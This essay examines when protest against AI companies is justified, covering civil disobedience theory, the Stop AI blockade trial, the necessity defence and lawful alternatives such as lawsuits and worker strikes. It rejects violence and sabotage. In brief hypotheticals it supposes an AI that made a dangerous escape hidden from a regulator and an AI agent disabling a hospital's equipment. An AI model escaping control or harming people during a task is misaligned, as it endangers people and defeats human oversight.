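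The clearest recent evidence that a radical group can help moderate ones comes from a disruptive but nonviolent protest. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil brought parts of the motorway around London to a standstill. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after, for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that had taken no part. Support for climate policies did not measurably change. An AI protest that blocks a road might win supporters for moderate groups in the same way, but that support would not necessarily change the law, and the survey provides no evidence that firebombs would have done better.

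## When is protest against AI companies justified, and what if institutions fail?

Just Stop Oil's motorway protest broke the law, but it left climate policy to Parliament. The activists could not have ended oil drilling from a gantry above the road. Protesters against AI companies can likewise press those with the authority to stop an AI system to do so. A self-appointed group goes further and imposes the stop itself. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the activists would go back to persuasion or impose the stop anyway if the government or company heard their case and refused.

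### From marches to firebombs

Marches, petitions and letters to politicians are clearly persuasion. PauseAI relies on lawful methods like these, and in February 2026 it marched in London with Pull the Plug, a newer British group. Unlike PauseAI, Stop AI wants a permanent ban and has blocked companies' doors.

An employee who resigns in protest withdraws only their own labour. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing his shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, because he wanted to speak freely about safety. Whistleblowers give evidence to people who can act on it, so they also leave the decision to others. California's law on frontier developers protects certain safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

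Hunger strikes put more pressure on their targets. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went without food outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days in 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike when his body was "beginning to shut down". Amodei remained free to refuse, however distressing the strike was, and Reichstadter harmed only himself.

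A blockade stops other people from working, if only for an hour, but it is still mainly persuasion if the protesters sit in the open, expect the police to remove them and could not halt the company's work. It becomes an attempt to force the company to stop if they try to keep staff out until it gives in.

Property damage usually goes beyond justified protest. Painting an office door can send a message, but someone who wrecks the servers running a training job has decided on his own to stop it. Violence against people is unjustified even when the attacker hopes to change a politician's vote, because a threat frightens the politician without giving him any reason to agree.

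Whether an act of protest tries to persuade the people who decide or to replace them is a separate question from whether it is legal. An engineer who leaks secret test results, for example, may commit a crime while leaving the decision entirely to the public.

### Civil and uncivil disobedience

John Rawls gave the best-known account of justified law-breaking in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His account applies to a democracy that is nearly just but still commits serious injustices. He saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, so it has to be public, non-violent and conscientious, and protesters must be willing to accept the legal consequences.

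Rawls set three conditions for justifying civil disobedience. The injustice must be substantial and clear, by which he mainly meant violations of equal basic liberties or of fair equality of opportunity. Ordinary good-faith political appeals must have failed, although he allowed that people might not have to try them first in extreme cases. And if many groups have equally good reasons to break the law, they may have to limit their disobedience, because respect for the law could otherwise collapse.

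Opponents of AI have the most trouble showing that the injustice is clear. Any citizen can see the wrong when a state denies people the vote because of their race, but the claim that a training run endangers humanity is a prediction, and informed people disagree about it. An activist could reply that exposing people to a serious risk without asking them is unjust, and that even a 5% chance of catastrophe is serious. That is a good reply, but it is a better argument for public control of AI than for a permanent ban, because much of the complaint would disappear if the public were asked and accepted the risk.

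Candice Delmas defends a wider range of protest in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that disobedience can be justified even when it is covert, evasive, offensive or, in some cases, violent. Someone who smuggles refugees to safety, for example, has to act secretly and avoid the police. Delmas argues that the duties to be fair, support just institutions and help others in danger, which philosophers often give as reasons to obey the law, can also require people to resist a law or institution that does serious wrong.

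Delmas's argument applies best to AI when a protest must be secret to be useful. Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI made a dangerous escape and that her company hid the evidence from the regulator. If she leaks the evidence anonymously and tries to avoid getting caught, she fails Rawls's test of openness, but she may well be justified, particularly if the official channels have ignored her. Secret sabotage is much harder to defend on the same grounds, because Delmas expects people who break the law to respect others' interests, including their lives and physical safety, and a saboteur can rarely be sure who depends on the machine he destroys.

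### The Stop AI trial

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The police told them that they were on private property and could continue protesting on a public pavement a few feet away, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. They refused to move, so the police cited them.

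Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Her co-defendants were Reichstadter and the Stop AI co-founder who later disappeared, but she was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, meaning that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. The defence also subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of his product, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025.

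Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, a decision Mishaan attributed to concerns about free speech. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, with seven to be served, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest.

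District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". A chained door could trap people in a fire, which is a good reason to choose another form of protest. Otherwise, the blockade fits Rawls's description of civil disobedience quite well. Kaufmyn acted openly, hurt nobody and said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. It is less clear whether the blockade met his conditions for justification, since the danger was disputed and the police had offered her somewhere to protest a few steps away.

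Stop AI has since begun demonstrating outside City Hall. "Really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies," Kaufmyn said of the legislators inside. A city government has little power over frontier AI, but it has public authority, so the group is now trying to persuade legislators.

### The necessity defence

The law sometimes excuses a crime that prevents something worse. A prisoner may escape from a burning jail, and a person lost in the woods may take food from a cabin to survive. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) lists six things a defendant in California must prove, each more likely than not. The table applies them to the blockade and to an imagined contractor who unplugs a computer without permission because an AI agent running on it is disabling a hospital's equipment.

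| What the defendant must prove | The blockade | The contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Doubtful, because nobody could say when the harm would come | Yes |
| Had no adequate legal alternative | No, since she could protest nearby, lobby or sue | Yes, if nobody in charge could respond in time |
| Did not create a greater danger | Probably | Yes, if nothing vital ran on the computer |
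| Actually believed the act was necessary | Probably | Yes |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Doubtful, because the company could carry on | Yes |
| Did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Yes | Yes, unless the contractor had released the agent |

A defendant who fails on any of these loses the defence. Russell's testimony could have helped Kaufmyn show that the danger was serious, but not that chaining a door on a Saturday would reduce that danger. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that the necessity argument did not persuade the jury. Juries don't give reasons, so we don't know which part failed.

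Defendants succeed more often with the necessity argument when breaking the law directly solves their problem. In 1998, a California appeals court held that a homeless man who broke a ban on sleeping in a park could argue necessity, because he needed sleep and could not afford to sleep anywhere else.

Federal courts have gone further and ruled out the defence for a whole class of protest. In December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the walls and chanted against American involvement in El Salvador. Three appealed against their convictions, arguing that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the convictions in *United States v. Schoon* (Boochever, 1991).

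Boochever distinguished direct from indirect civil disobedience. Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters were engaged in direct disobedience because they broke the very rule they were protesting against. It would also be direct if a city ordered workers to put a suspected carcinogen in the drinking water and residents blocked the delivery. The Tucson protesters' disobedience was indirect, because they had no objection to the laws against obstructing a tax office and broke them to draw attention to something else. Boochever gave three reasons why necessity could never excuse indirect disobedience.

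He reasoned that a policy the government has lawfully adopted is not, merely by existing, a harm that courts can recognise, and the protesters had not claimed that the policy was unconstitutional. He also found the connection between the crime and its intended result too weak. Running from a burning cell saves the prisoner immediately, but blocking a tax office saves nobody in El Salvador unless Congress then changes its mind. Finally, he said protesters always have a legal alternative, because they can ask Congress to act, even if it is very unlikely to agree.

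*Schoon* did not bind the Californian court that tried Kaufmyn, and it fits her case imperfectly. OpenAI is a private company, so she was not simply opposing a policy that Congress had adopted. She also blocked the door of the organisation she thought dangerous, whereas the tax office in *Schoon* had no direct role in the war. But the problem of cause and effect remains, because OpenAI's models run on computers elsewhere and a locked office door would not have stopped them.

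The necessity defence also requires protesters to present a symbolic protest as if it were a real shutdown. In a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, an activist said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", which is a claim to have persuaded people. The same activist asserted a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat. The defence depends on this second claim, which makes the protesters' conduct look less like civil disobedience and more like an attempt to make the shutdown decision themselves.

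Some lawyers think that courts exclude the defence too readily. Lambek (1987), in *Necessity and International Law*, argued that judges who kept peace activists' evidence from the jury were denying them a constitutional right. In *Schoon*, one judge agreed with the result but doubted that earlier rulings allowed the court to exclude the defence in every such case. In Minnesota, climate activists who had forced oil pipelines to shut down tried to use the defence because, one of them said, the political system "will not respond". A judge acquitted the activists who went to trial in 2018, but only because the prosecution had not proved that they had damaged the pipelines.

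Letting a jury hear the evidence would be fairer to defendants, and it would do little harm if juries still applied every part of the test. But it would not establish a right to shut down AI. Boochever observed that the defence lets people act as "individual legislatures", making an exception to the law when a real legislature would have made the same one. Few legislatures would make an exception for any citizen who padlocked a company's offices out of sincere fear of the company.

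### The argument from emergency

A stranger may break down a door without permission to save a child from a fire, and some people could reason about AI in the same way. Suppose that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, that no government will act in time and that no company will stop. Waiting for someone with authority would then be fatal, and respect for voters would be no reason to wait, because they would die too. People could still punish the rescuers if they turned out to be wrong, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake of not acting.

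The developers have made this argument harder to dismiss. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, Amodei suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that AI would lead to disastrous outcomes. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told a Stop AI press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for non-violent action, but if the comparison were exact, most people would accept violence, since a bystander may use force against a gunman when nothing else will save the victim.

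If all these premises were true and force would work, it would be hard to tell people to wait. But the usual conditions for using force to defend others require much more than sincere belief.

Defensive force is normally justified only when an attack is imminent. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can fairly object that this rule is too strict. If a kidnapper has announced that he will kill his prisoner next week, she need not wait for him to raise the knife. She may act earlier if she will have no later chance to escape. But she knows what the kidnapper intends and roughly how long she has, while nobody knows which training run would be the last that could be stopped safely. Anyone who believed in 2023 that the last chance had come was wrong if there is still time to act now.

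Force must also be necessary, which means that no other way of preventing the harm is available. Governments and companies were slow in 2026, but the US government took two models offline, companies paused training and members of Congress proposed several kinds of shutdown law. Activists may be right that this was inadequate, but failing to persuade people does not mean that peaceful means were unavailable. Boochever pointed out that nobody had systematically kept the Tucson protesters out of the democratic process. If a government banned criticism of AI companies, closed the courts to their opponents and cancelled elections, the case for resistance would be much stronger. Foreigners already have a better complaint than Americans because they cannot vote in US elections, though they can still press their own governments to act.

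The chance of success causes even more difficulty. With eight billion lives at stake, changing the risk of extinction by even one in 100,000 would mean 80,000 lives saved or lost on average. Almost any crime that might reduce the risk could therefore seem worthwhile, but an attack could also raise the risk, for example by making politicians unwilling to be seen agreeing with the attacker. An attacker needs good evidence that an attack would help more than it would hurt, and the record of political violence offers little such evidence.

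The proportionality requirement is easier to meet if the attacker is right about everything else, since even a death is a small harm compared with extinction. But the harm to the victim is nearly certain, while the benefit depends on many guesses all being right. Someone who throws a firebomb at a house also endangers family members, guards and neighbours. The blockade of OpenAI's door did far less harm, so proportionality is a much weaker objection to it.

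Finally, the person attacked must be liable, meaning that because of something they have done, using force against them would not wrong them. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people become liable through moral responsibility for an unjust threat. A chief executive who knowingly ran a reckless project could meet that description, though one who honestly believed he was making AI safer would be less responsible. A receptionist, a cleaner or a councillor who voted for a data centre is much further from meeting it. Even a responsible person is not a legitimate target if harming them would not remove the threat, and killing a chief executive would not remove it if another executive could take over the next morning.

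A contractor who unplugs an agent during an attack could meet all these conditions, but someone who bombs a laboratory because of a forecast could meet them only with knowledge that nobody currently has. Protesters can defend non-violent blockades as a way to persuade people, so they do not need the emergency argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has stated the danger about as strongly as anyone, and he rejects individual violence. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an international ban on large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing governments enforcing a rule announced in advance and applied to everyone, so a developer could avoid a strike by obeying it. Critics saw little difference between this and a call for terrorism, but a lone attacker gives victims no such rule to follow.

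Yudkowsky also thinks individual violence would fail, since only a halt that binds every developer would prevent the disaster he predicts. Someone who shares his fear therefore has a particularly good reason not to attack a single company. An airstrike could still start a war, so his distinction between state force and individual violence is a better defence against the charge of terrorism than against doubts about the policy.

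### Lawful routes when Congress stalls

On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, where Kaufmyn had stood trial. They want an order against further development of the most advanced models, which is what Stop AI had been demanding outside OpenAI. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative among the plaintiffs. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs rely on Californian law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

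The suit will be difficult to win. Private plaintiffs who use California's unfair-competition law must show that they have lost money or property, which is hard to do when the main complaint is about a future catastrophe. The judge would also have to decide how dangerous the models are and write an order that the companies could follow. Law360's headline, *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, signalled lawyers' scepticism. But even an unsuccessful case could be useful if it forced the companies to hand over internal records about their models.

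State attorneys general are better placed to sue, because they represent the public and need not have lost money themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. On 28 September he asked for an order halting the development of new models without outside oversight, arguing that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). He filed the request in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026), so a local judge may have to rule on a question that affects the whole world. The judge had not decided by mid-November.

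Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Besides financial penalties, they want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models follow human values. An OpenAI spokesman replied to Florida that the company wanted rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". An order against OpenAI alone would indeed leave its competitors free to continue. But OpenAI's preference for a general law is no reason for a court to ignore a danger the company itself creates.

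Local governments can refuse permission for the buildings that AI depends on. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to these projects, counted $18 billion of American data centres blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. Residents can therefore stop construction through planning hearings, at least for a while. This isn't evidence that anyone has stopped a model, because a developer can build in another county and delayed projects may still go ahead. Councils have a mandate to decide about land, water and noise, so a councillor who rejected a data centre solely because of extinction risk would be using planning powers for something they were not designed to settle.

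Voters can replace members of Congress every two years, which is slow for people who expect a catastrophe soon. Californians can bypass their legislature by collecting about 550,000 signatures to put a proposed law on the ballot. The campaign would need money and face heavy spending by the companies, but a law that passed would have a mandate from voters that no protest group could claim. Some of the companies' most important offices are in California, so a state law could apply to much of their work.

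Employees can influence a company in a way outsiders can't, by refusing to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, though the Pentagon found other suppliers. The employees had sabotaged nothing and had left the decision to Google's executives, who could have accepted more resignations and carried on.

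The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI did not threaten to stop work. If enough of them refused to start a training run until outside experts had examined it, their employer would struggle to replace them. American labour law protects many workers who act together over pay and conditions, but it might not protect a strike over a danger to the public, so the strikers could lose their jobs. A strike at several companies would achieve more than a strike at one, because no company could then count on getting ahead while its rivals' staff were out.
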